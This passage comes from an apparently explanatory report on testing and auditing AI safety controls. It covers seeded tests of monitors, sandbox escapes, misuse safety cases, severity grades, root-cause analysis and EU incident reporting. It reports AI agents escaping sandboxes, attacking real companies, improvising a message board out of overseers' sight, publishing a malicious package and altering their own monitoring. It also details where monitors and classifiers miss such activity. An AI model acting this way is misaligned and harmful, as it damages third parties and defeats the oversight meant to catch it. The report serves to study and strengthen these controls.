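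Figures from a vendor's test can mislead a buyer about the workload. In a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless sessions, the monitor in the example would raise about 475 true alerts and perhaps one false alert. More than 99% of its alerts would therefore be true, compared with fewer than 1% on the company's real traffic. Overall accuracy is even less useful, since a monitor that never raised an alert would be correct on about 99.999% of that traffic.

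A test on 500 harmless sessions is also too small to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. Even if the monitor flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, which would mean 6,000 false alerts a day. Harmless sessions are easy to find, so the tester should run the monitor on tens of thousands of them from live traffic.

### What 60 planted violations prove

Testing safeguards on harmful sessions is difficult because nobody knows which ten of the million sessions are harmful. Seeded tests avoid this problem because the tester knows which cases are violations.

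If the tester plants 60 violations and the monitor catches them all, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that recall is at least about 95%, using the same formula as for a sample of approvals. One miss would lower that limit to about 92%. Showing that recall is at least 99% would take 299 planted violations with no misses.

As with errors planted for human reviewers, the conclusion holds only for violations like those planted. If all 60 involved an agent deleting files, the result is no evidence that the monitor would catch an agent copying customer data. Suppose four in five real violations resemble the planted ones, and the monitor catches 95% of those but only 40% of the rest. Its overall recall is then 84%. Spreading the 60 evenly across five kinds of violation does not solve the problem, because catching all 12 of one kind supports a recall of only about 78% for that kind.

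Planted cases can also be too similar. If a language model wrote all 60 by varying three originals, the test may provide little more evidence than three cases would, and catching all three would support a recall of only 37%. The engineers who build the monitor should not see the planted cases, or they may tune the monitor to catch those cases in particular.

The stage at which testers count catches matters as much as the number of violations they plant. Suppose the monitor flags 57 of the 60, a later filter passes 48 of those to human reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 36. The company could truthfully report that its monitor catches 95%, even though the control as a whole catches 60%. GovAI found this gap in what companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted transcripts, but not how many of those reach human review. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every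 transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to report what share reaches reviewers, what share reviewers escalate, and how much time passes between attack and detection.

To measure the reviewers fairly, the tester has to keep them from guessing which alerts are planted. Planting sixty violations in one day would raise the share of true alerts from 1% to about 6%, which might make reviewers more careful than usual. Planting two a day for a month would hardly change that share. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted cases so that none of them shuts down a real product.

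Live traffic can reveal kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its probes do not flag to the next stage of review. In the example with a million sessions a day, a monitor with 95% recall misses about 15 harmful sessions a month, and a 5% sample would contain fewer than one of them on average. If recall fell to 50%, the monitor would miss 150 a month and the sample would contain seven or eight. A sample of this size can therefore reveal a large drop in recall but not a small one, and only if the next stage detects the violations that the monitor missed.

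### Testing a sandbox

The formula for planted violations doesn't suit a sandbox. A sandbox fails if something finds a single hole in it, and 300 failed attempts to escape by one route reveal little about the other routes. The tester needs varied attempts, under the conditions in which real models would try hardest to get out.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident shows how much those conditions matter. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. A short test with solvable tasks could easily have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's pre-release tests had a similar gap, since they had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of realism and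 no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic has now added misconfigured exercises of this kind.

Testers should also assess the sandbox separately from the model inside it. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs, while Claude Mythos 5.1 never did. The newer model's result is encouraging, but even a sandbox with an open connection would have had no escapes in those tests if it had held only Mythos 5.1. Testing the sandbox itself requires a determined attempt to get out.

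OpenAI is adding automated probers that regularly test whether its controls work, and tripwires, which are decoys placed where an intruder might look. A tripwire should raise very few false alarms, because no legitimate task has a reason to touch it. But it only detects a model that touches it, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing escaped.

### Five steps for evaluating misuse safeguards

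Seeded tests produce numbers, but a developer still has to decide what the numbers should be and whether they are good enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process for safeguards against misuse, meaning those that stop people from getting harmful help from a model:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns its policies into claims about safeguards. "Users may not use the model for cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from using the model for cyberattacks". The claim should name the kinds of people the safeguards must stop and any assumptions.
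2. **Establish a safeguards plan.** The developer lists safeguards that block harmful behaviour, those that keep dangerous people from getting access at all, and those that keep the others working over time.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include attempts by a red team (testers who try to defeat the safeguards), tests on existing sets of harmful requests, and automated tests. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
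4. **Plan regular reassessment.** Safeguards that were strong enough at release can weaken as people find new ways around them.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification, shares it with relevant outsiders for criticism and, ideally, publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

The requirements sensibly come before the results, but their wording is a weak point. Taken literally, "must prevent" requires 100% recall, which no filter achieves. The requirement therefore needs a measurable threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' frameworks largely lack such thresholds.

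### From effort to risk

A recall figure does not measure how much harm will get through. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the effort it takes to defeat the safeguards and using it to estimate risk. In their example, a developer wants to show that an assistant does not help novices cause large-scale harm beyond a set threshold. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

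Experts first write harmful requests that represent the work a novice would need help with. Red team members try to get useful answers, and the developer records how long each answer takes them. It grades answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Because bans would interrupt the main test, the developer leaves accounts active and tells testers when they would have lost one. It then adds the time that a separate team needed to get around a ban.

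The developer then estimates risk in three situations: with no assistant, with an unguarded assistant, and with the guarded one. In each case:

risk = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*. The safeguards affect the result through *p*. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them, where *E*(*r*) is the extra time that the red team measured. The chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with safeguards equals the chance after *r*/*Q* days without them.

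In an invented example, 100 people a year make an attempt. Ninety give up after 30 days and ten after 120 days, and the safeguards double the time that everything takes. The chances of success might be:

| Situation | After 30 days | After 120 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 2.80 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 5% | 0.68 |

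The guarded assistant adds 0.49 successes a year to the existing risk, compared with 2.61 for the unguarded one. Most of this reduction comes from people who run out of patience and give up. The developer can multiply the added successes by the damage per success and compare the result with its threshold.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They admit that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. Each could fail in a way that matters:

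| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks of effort | A more capable model shortens the work to days |
| The number of attempts a year is fixed and they are evenly spread | News of a weakness prompts many people to try at once |
| Attempts are independent | People share what worked |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It also encourages people who would never have tried |
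| Safeguards slow people down but do not change what they ask | People who meet a refusal ask for something else |
| Extra requests beyond a fixed daily number bring no benefit | Heavy use turns out to help |

 

Of the six assumptions, independence is the most likely to make the estimate too low, because one weakness in the safeguards can help everybody at once. In the invented example, if somebody published a method that removed the extra effort, the added risk would return to 2.61 successes a year. That is more than five times the estimate, and nobody could have predicted it by averaging over red team members.

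Clymer and colleagues deal with the problem by having the red team keep working after release and giving the developer one month to respond. In their simulation, safeguards collapse suddenly, but risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attempts take time, so responding within one month is quick enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and leave harms that somebody could cause within days as an open question.

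Much of the remaining evidence is expert judgement about matters such as whether the requests are representative and whether the model's inputs are cautious enough. But if every input is cautious, the developer may restrict a product that was safe.

The claim that the safeguards will stay in place has the weakest support in this safety case. It relies on the developer's own procedures and on the view that nobody outside the company is likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. But most of the failures of 2026 began inside companies, with wrong settings and with agents that changed the monitoring themselves. A developer using this safety case should therefore add its coverage test results as evidence for the claim.

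### Searching old records for failures

After an incident, a company can search its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's first search found three in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, but that figure is not a failure rate.

The figure includes only break-ins, not every run in which the sandbox was open. The runs also differed in how strongly they pushed a model to leave the exercise. If only 1,000 of them had both an open connection and a task that the model could not finish, the six harmful runs would be 0.6% of that group. Four of the six were repeats of one evaluation, and in all four the model attacked the same company, so those runs are not independent. In a simulation built to provoke such behaviour, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Neither figure predicts what would happen in another company's tests.

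The number of incidents found also depends on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic missed the fourth incident because its first search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. It found those transcripts while gathering records for METR, the outside evaluator. A better reviewer would not have caught the incident in the first search, because the transcripts were not included in it.

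Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This scan is much stronger evidence on coverage, since it included about 3,400 times as many transcripts. It is weaker evidence on recall, because finding four out of four known incidents shows only that recall is at least about 47% at 95% confidence, and Anthropic knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the scan. The second stage did not review the 98% of transcripts that the first stage discarded. The result also does not rule out milder incidents.

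A tester would learn more from planting altered copies of known incidents among the records and counting how many the scan finds than from reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts. If the tester read 3,000 discarded transcripts and found nothing harmful, up to 0.1% of the rest, or about 470,000 transcripts, could still be harmful.

### Would today's monitors have caught the July activity?

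OpenAI replayed the July records through its current monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to The Tribune. OpenAI has published no independent validation of the replay.

The starting point of the replay is unclear. In OpenAI's own timeline, agents reached the internet about 76 hours before Hugging Face's systems first disclosed internal data to them. An alert 30 minutes after they reached the internet would have come more than three days before the disclosure, so the replay may have started from a later escape or included only some of the agents.

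Like Anthropic's test of its new blocking monitors, the replay is not independent of the incident, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after learning what had happened. OpenAI also wrote in its technical report that, for its reviews of past runs, it had improved its recall of this type of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". If the live monitors use the same improvements, the replay tests them on behaviour they were already adjusted to catch. The replay is good evidence that OpenAI has closed a known gap, but weak evidence that the monitors would catch a different failure.

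A case from September is more convincing, because nobody could have tuned the monitors to it in advance. During training, a model got onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The Tribune reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Still, it was another escape to the internet, and a company learns of its monitors' successes much more readily than of their misses.

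Testing monitors built for another purpose gives a fairer picture of how well detection works on new failures. Anthropic tested its auto-mode classifier, which blocks dangerous actions by its coding agent, on three of the company's own incidents. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. The research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and the classifier is instructed to allow intended exercises.

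Companies could get similar evidence by exchanging incidents. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so OpenAI could freeze its monitors and run them on it, provided its engineers had not already tuned them on it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming alongside recorded incidents, and the first three can cover behaviour that nobody has yet seen in an incident.

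### Making tests resemble real use

Models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test, so a good result in an artificial setting may not hold in real use. Testers can address this with more realistic tests, data from live use and repeated runs.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one way to make tests realistic. The company takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, another model simulates the software's responses using a snapshot of the original files. Errors in those responses can still show the agent that it is being tested, so the simulation has to improve as models do.

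Live data avoids that problem but brings others. Rare failures may take months to appear, and a change in users or tasks can be mistaken for a change in the model. OpenAI also points out that when a safeguard blocks an action, the company can learn less about what the model would have done without it.

Testers need to repeat runs because a single good result may be luck. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as a real company, but when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5% of the time. Test settings must also match real use, because a result from one configuration may not apply to another. OpenAI found that models were far less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its released products.

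### When a retest is due

The tester should fully retest a safeguard when the AI model it protects is replaced, or when the safeguard's own model, instructions or threshold change. OpenAI acknowledges that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. The tester should also repeat the relevant tests when the product gains a new use or tool, when somebody reports a new way around the safeguard, and after any incident the safeguard missed.

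Some changes give no such warning, and OpenAI notes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Testers can run coverage checks and plant a few violations every day with little effort. Two planted violations a day give 20 results every ten days. A monitor with 95% recall would miss four or more of those 20 only about 2% of the time, while one whose recall had fallen to 70% would do so 89% of the time. Four misses in ten days would therefore be a sensible trigger for a full retest.

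The faster harm could build up, the more often safeguards need full tests. The gap between tests plus the time needed for a repair must be shorter than the time risk takes to become unacceptable after a safeguard collapses. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to reach the threshold, so a developer that needed one month for repairs would have to test more often than every two months. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* favours a continuous signal of risk, for example from a programme that pays people to report weaknesses. No testing schedule is fast enough for a harm that could occur within hours, so the developer needs a safeguard that still holds when another one fails.

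## Rating a failure, finding its cause and testing the repair

After testing, an auditor has a list of deviations, such as late approvals, missed alerts and wrong settings. Not every deviation is a deficiency, because a control that lapses occasionally can still keep its risk within the accepted limit. The auditor checks whether each deviation results from a flaw in the control's design or operation. A flaw that leaves the risk less well covered than intended is a deficiency, and the auditor rates its severity so that managers can decide what to fix first.

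### The three grades

Under the PCAOB's rules, the severity of a control failure depends on how likely the company's controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be, not on whether an error has occurred. Otherwise, two companies with the same broken control would get different ratings because one had been lucky.

US financial auditors use three grades:

| Grade | Definition | Whom the auditor tells in writing |
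|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect errors in time during their normal work | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | Management and the board's audit committee |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the controls will not prevent or detect a material error in the accounts in time | Management and the audit committee, and the published opinion must be adverse |

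The definition of a significant deficiency mostly concerns who should be told about it, so two auditors can easily disagree about whether a given deficiency qualifies. Several minor deficiencies that affect the same account can together amount to a material weakness.

These grades suit AI less well than they suit financial accounts. An accounting error is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor, and auditors can usually measure it in money. There is no common unit for the harm done by a wrongly denied claim, a leaked medical record and an attack on another company's computers, and the people harmed are rarely investors.

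Accounting errors also tend to be limited in size. The PCAOB says that a company can generally overstate an account by no more than the amount it recorded, and that small errors are often more likely than large ones. Neither assumption is safe for AI. When Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour, and nothing in the exercise limited the number to 15. COSO warns that generative AI can scale errors as easily as good work, so a faulty prompt may produce the same mistake in every claim.

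Rare disasters are the most serious problem, because a remote chance does not count as a "reasonable possibility". Suppose a gap in a developer's controls has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing 10,000 deaths. The gap would cause ten deaths a year on average, yet an auditor could call the chance remote and decide that the gap was not a material weakness.

A company can keep the three grades and write its own definitions. The home insurer might reserve the top grade for gaps that create a reasonable possibility of ten or more customers suffering a serious loss before the insurer notices. A developer of advanced models should also give the top grade to any gap that could contribute to a catastrophe, even if the chance looks remote. So that not every finding gets the top grade, the developer could require the auditor to describe specifically how the gap might lead to the catastrophe.

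### Three findings at the insurer

Suppose the auditor finds that the head of claims technology approved a 2 a.m. prompt repair by phone but recorded the approval only at 9 a.m., and that no letters went out in between. This finding gets the lowest grade because the head had agreed to the change before it went live and an adjuster would have reviewed any denial it produced, so even a bad repair was unlikely to harm ten customers. The grade does not depend on the fact that no letters went out. The finding is still a deficiency because the insurer has no emergency procedure, and the same thing will happen the next time a prompt breaks at night.

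The six changes that went live in August without approval deserve a higher grade, even if the head later found nothing wrong with them. For up to two weeks, no second person had checked changes that could affect about 300 drafted denials. Adjusters still reviewed the drafts, so the auditor might choose the middle grade if tests show that adjusters catch most errors.

In November, an engineer testing the mailing system switched on a setting that sends denial letters without waiting for an adjuster's decision, then forgot to switch it off. The adjusters had plenty of other work, and nobody asked why the review queue was empty. A customer's complaint exposed the fault two weeks later, after 300 unreviewed denials had gone out.

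If one in ten of the 300 drafts is wrong, about 30 customers lost money they were owed, so this finding gets the top grade. It would get the same grade even if the insurer reopened all 300 claims and found every denial correct. The setting could also have stayed on for months, because the weekly accuracy test measures the model, not the review, and would have kept passing.

The third finding concerns two monitors that hold back any letter containing another customer's personal details. One stopped in September when engineers moved it to a new server, and nobody noticed for two weeks. The insurer knows of no customer who received someone else's details. The severity of the finding depends mostly on the monitor that kept running.

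### When another control lowers the rating

A compensating control can lower the rating, but the PCAOB requires it to be precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material. Suppose ten of the roughly 2,000 letters the insurer sends in two weeks contained another customer's details. With no monitor, all ten would have gone out, which is enough for the most severe grade. If the remaining monitor catches 80% of such letters, about two would have gone out, and the auditor can lower the finding to the middle grade. The lowest grade would be too lenient, because the insurer went two weeks without noticing that a monitor had stopped.

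Before lowering the grade, the auditor needs evidence that the remaining monitor:

- checked every letter throughout the two weeks, which the auditor can confirm by comparing its log with the mailing records
- catches 80% of letters with this particular fault, as measured with planted examples
- held the letters back and did not merely record them
- does not depend on the same server as the other monitor, since the next move could then stop both

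Managers might offer the accuracy test and the customers' right to appeal as compensating controls for the unreviewed denials, but neither lowers the rating. The accuracy test can show that the model has become worse on average, but it cannot identify a customer whom the insurer has wrongly denied. Appeals depend on customers realising that the denial was wrong. If half of the 30 realised this, the other 15 would still be out of pocket, which is above the limit of ten.

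Managers who have just received a bad rating have a strong reason to look for something that might have limited the damage. An insurer has much better grounds for relying on compensating controls if it names them in its risk table beforehand and tests them regularly.

### Looking past the last person involved

Root-cause analysis is a search for the conditions that allowed a failure, so that the repair also prevents similar failures. Investigators often stop too early, at the last person or setting involved. If the insurer's analysis ends with the engineer who forgot to switch off a setting in November, the insurer will switch it off, remind its engineers to be careful, and have the same problem when somebody else forgets.

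The engineer was able to change how live letters were sent because the two-person rule covered the claims tool but not the mailing system. The fault lasted two weeks because nobody compared the number of denials sent with the number of decisions adjusters entered. The insurer can extend the rule to the mailing system and have software compare the two numbers every day, and neither repair depends on an engineer remembering a step.

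The search for a cause can also go too far. An auditor would struggle to test a repair for a cause like "the company values speed over care", even if it is true. A good place to stop is at a condition that someone at the company can change, if changing it earlier would have prevented or shortened the failure.

Investigators should save the logs and settings before anyone repairs the system, because the repair may destroy evidence. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. After a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

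Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose three types of cause:

| Type of cause | What it includes |
|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools available and the information the agent receives |
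| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry the action out |

"Cognitive" here describes an agent's visible behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. The cognitive error is the cause closest to the harm, but it arises from the system and its context. An investigator who stops at "the model misunderstood the task", or at blaming the engineer, has not yet explained what led to the error.

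A failure may also have no single root cause. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from a combination of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

Investigators need different records to identify each type of cause, including activity logs, the model's written reasoning, a history of changes and any errors from its tools. Without these records, they are mostly guessing. Ezell and colleagues suggested causes of all three types for a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that exposed confidential data, but could not confirm them from public information.

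The scheme is weaker on how companies supervise their systems. It draws on an aviation classification with separate levels for supervision and for the organisation, but it has no such categories. An investigator could use it to explain why an agent attacked a real company and still overlook the misunderstanding between two companies that left the internet connection open. It therefore works better alongside a separate analysis of the controls.

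### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

On July 30, 2026, a week after it began searching its records, Anthropic published its first diagnosis of the break-ins during its hacking tests. It judged the three incidents it had found "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is how far a model acts as its developers intend. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, so Anthropic thought it arguably reasonable that they mistook real systems for simulated ones. It was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real.

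On August 31, Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. On September 9, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

Its experiments had weakened the July explanation. Researchers edited the record of Mythos 5's run to make it clearer that the systems were real, then let the model continue from there. It behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the same evidence without the events leading up to it. The newest model's decision to stop also looked like luck, since it usually carried on in reruns.

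Claude Opus 4.7 failed for a different reason. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so stating the permitted targets in the prompt is a promising repair. Correcting only the false statement about internet access might have changed little for Mythos 5.

The two diagnoses lead to different repairs, which need different tests:

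| Diagnosis | Repairs | A test of the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | Check that the sandbox is sealed before each run, state the limits in the prompt, and block attempts to escape | Try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox |
| Alignment failure | Fix training tasks that reward cheating, and add training aimed at better conduct | Give new models exercises that they cannot finish within the rules |

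Anthropic believes that sealing the environments would have prevented all four incidents it eventually found. But that repair would not change the models' tendencies, which matter whenever someone deliberately gives a model internet access, as the UK AI Security Institute did. Better training alone is not enough either. In the simulation where Mythos 5 usually took a severely harmful action, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

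Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single root cause in its training. Such reasoning appeared in training records but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. More alignment training reduced it. This repair seems to help, but Anthropic cannot fully explain the fault, so it is hard to predict where the repair will fail.

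A company has some reason to prefer an operational diagnosis, because a wrong setting is cheaper to fix and less alarming to customers than a flaw in the model it sells. Anthropic's revision went against that interest. In its July post, Anthropic had warned that the account reflected its current understanding. A first diagnosis should always include such a warning and a date for revisiting it.

### Retesting the repair and closing the finding

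A repair often works at first because the people who made it are watching closely, or because the conditions that caused the failure have not returned. OpenAI's rebuilt package service, for instance, kept agents off the internet for about 47 hours in July before they regained access.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 6115*, a company can ask its auditor to report on whether a material weakness still exists. Managers must first declare that specific controls now meet the control objective, and support this with evidence. The auditor must then test both the design and operation of every control needed to meet that objective, including older ones that nobody changed.

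The waiting period depends on how often the control operates. The auditor can test a daily control on almost any date, but can usually test a control over year-end accounts only at the next year-end. The insurer makes about 20 changes a month, so it would need about three months to accumulate a sample of 59.

Even that sample might not test the repair. The August approvals were late because the head was on leave and had not named a deputy. If the insurer now requires a deputy, the new rule operates only when the head is away, so 59 prompt approvals by the head are no evidence that it works. The auditor has to wait until the head is next on leave or arrange a trial absence.

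The finding should stay open at its original grade until the retest, unless the insurer adds a temporary compensating control and the auditor tests it. To catch unreviewed denials, an employee could compare letters with adjusters' decisions by hand every day. The insurer also has to reopen the 300 claims, because repairing the mailing system does not compensate customers whose claims were wrongly denied.

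The control owner should declare the repair ready, but someone who neither made it nor is responsible for the control should test it and close the finding. An owner with a bonus or a launch date at stake may sincerely but wrongly believe that the repair works. Under *AS 6115*, managers likewise state that the problem is fixed, and the auditor gives an opinion on that statement. Independent closure takes time, and a long queue of open findings can make the urgent ones easy to miss. As a reasonable compromise, owners can close findings of the lowest grade themselves while an auditor rechecks a random sample.

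### When a company must tell the EU

The EU AI Act sets no number of days for reporting serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must report "without undue delay", as the European Commission's *Recital 115* page confirms. The day limits are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the Act:

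| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

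The reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

These limits are easy to confuse with others. The Act's own limits of 15, ten and two days are in Article 73 and apply to high-risk AI systems. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, attributes limits of 15 and two days to Article 55, which covers general-purpose models.

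The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company with poor monitoring can report later. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24. If they counted as serious cybersecurity breaches, the code's deadline for an initial report was July 29. Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August, so the reporting period for it would have started about seven months after the break-in.

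An initial report must describe the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, but the root-cause analysis can come later. That is sensible, given how much Anthropic's diagnosis changed in six weeks.

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over these providers since August 2, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. It also reports that the Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it. OpenAI did report an incident in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board, but Nolan writes that the Commission would not disclose when the report arrived. Herbosch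 (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The code's reporting deadlines depend on harm a model has already led to, whereas an auditor rates a deficiency by the harm it could cause. A developer could find that its main monitor had been off for a month, give the finding the top grade, and have nothing to report because no harm had followed. The code calls for data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident.

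The code also counts an incident as resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures, and it doesn't require the company to retest them. A company could therefore send its final report before anyone knew whether the repair worked. The 60-day limit leaves time to retest a control that operates every day, but a monthly control would operate only about twice in that time.

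## Who judges the controls, and how far their opinion can be relied on

Customers, investors and regulators can rarely test an AI company's controls themselves, so they have to rely on the opinion of someone who has. On September 29, 2026, six companies promised to obtain such opinions. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about controls on the most advanced models. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.)

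### Four roles

The accord divides the work among four groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The last column below shows what each group might do about a monitor whose alerts go to an inbox nobody reads.

| Group | Task under the accord | Response to the unread inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who run the controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and keep models from getting into other systems | Run the monitor and answer its alerts |
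| Internal team | Check that controls and monitoring work as intended and that staff fix any problems | Plant a violation and discover that nobody received the alert |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Repeat some of the internal team's tests and ask how long the fault lasted |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other groups and make sure problems get fixed | Give managers a deadline and ask for a retest |

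The internal team knows the systems best, but it works for the company it is judging. The outside auditor is freer to criticise but sees only what the company shows it. The committee can order managers to act, but it depends on the other groups to report problems.

CNA reports that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

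The auditor may therefore start work a month before the company has any standards to audit against. If the company adopts its standards in late January and the committee meets that week, the committee can learn about the controls' design but hardly anything about how they operate. A report on six months of operation under the new standards could not come before the end of July.

The White House also wrote that the companies would hire the auditor "to monitor model safety", which is different from judging the companies' own monitoring. An auditor who monitors the models is running a control, so somebody else has to judge whether that control works.

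### What the accord leaves open

The accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be, what methods to use or whether anyone must publish the results, according to National Law Review. It has no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. The government will not appoint a common auditor, and the companies have no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although they plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Some large technology companies have not signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports.

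A favourable report is less reliable when companies choose their auditors, because a company can discard an unfavourable report and try another auditor. Suppose 20 companies in 100 have a serious control failure, and an auditor finds such a failure 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Eight of the 20 get a favourable report, along with the 80 sound companies, so about 9% of companies with a favourable report have a serious failure. If the other 12 each try a second auditor, whose chance of finding the failure is independent of the first's, about 13 of the 20 end up with a favourable report, and that share rises to about 14%. Requiring companies to disclose every auditor they engage would remove most of the advantage of trying a second one.

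Supporters of a voluntary scheme can argue that AI companies know things about their technology that regulators don't, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests might stay relevant longer than instructions for building a model. The scheme is also fast. The companies' first deadline falls three months after they signed, whereas the EU has postponed its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems by 16 months.

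The argument against the accord is that a company can ignore it without legal consequence. Trump called it "morally binding", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that he described the approach as "self-policing". Such a promise is least reliable when it is most needed, for example when an auditor finds a serious problem a week before a valuable release. Because companies do not have to publish the reports, outsiders may hear only that a model "passed".

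The accord allows for its measures to become law, so the companies' first year could serve as a trial. Until their auditors' reports appear, with the scope and criteria stated, a company's signature is evidence only that it has a plan.

### How to read an opinion

Suppose a company announces that "an independent auditor found our safety controls effective". Before relying on this, a reader should look for six things in the auditor's report:

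| What to look for | How a favourable opinion could mislead |
|---|---|
| Scope: which systems and controls the auditor examined | The auditor examined the public chatbot but not the agents that staff use |
| Criteria: what the auditor compared the controls with | The company wrote its own criteria and set no threshold for failure |
| Period: one date or several months | The controls worked on the day of the visit |
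| Access: what the auditor could see and test | The auditor read only documents that the company had selected |
| Exceptions: which deviations the auditor found | A monitor was off for two weeks, and only an appendix mentions it |
| Payment and terms: who paid, and who could change or block the report | The company could have stopped an unfavourable report |

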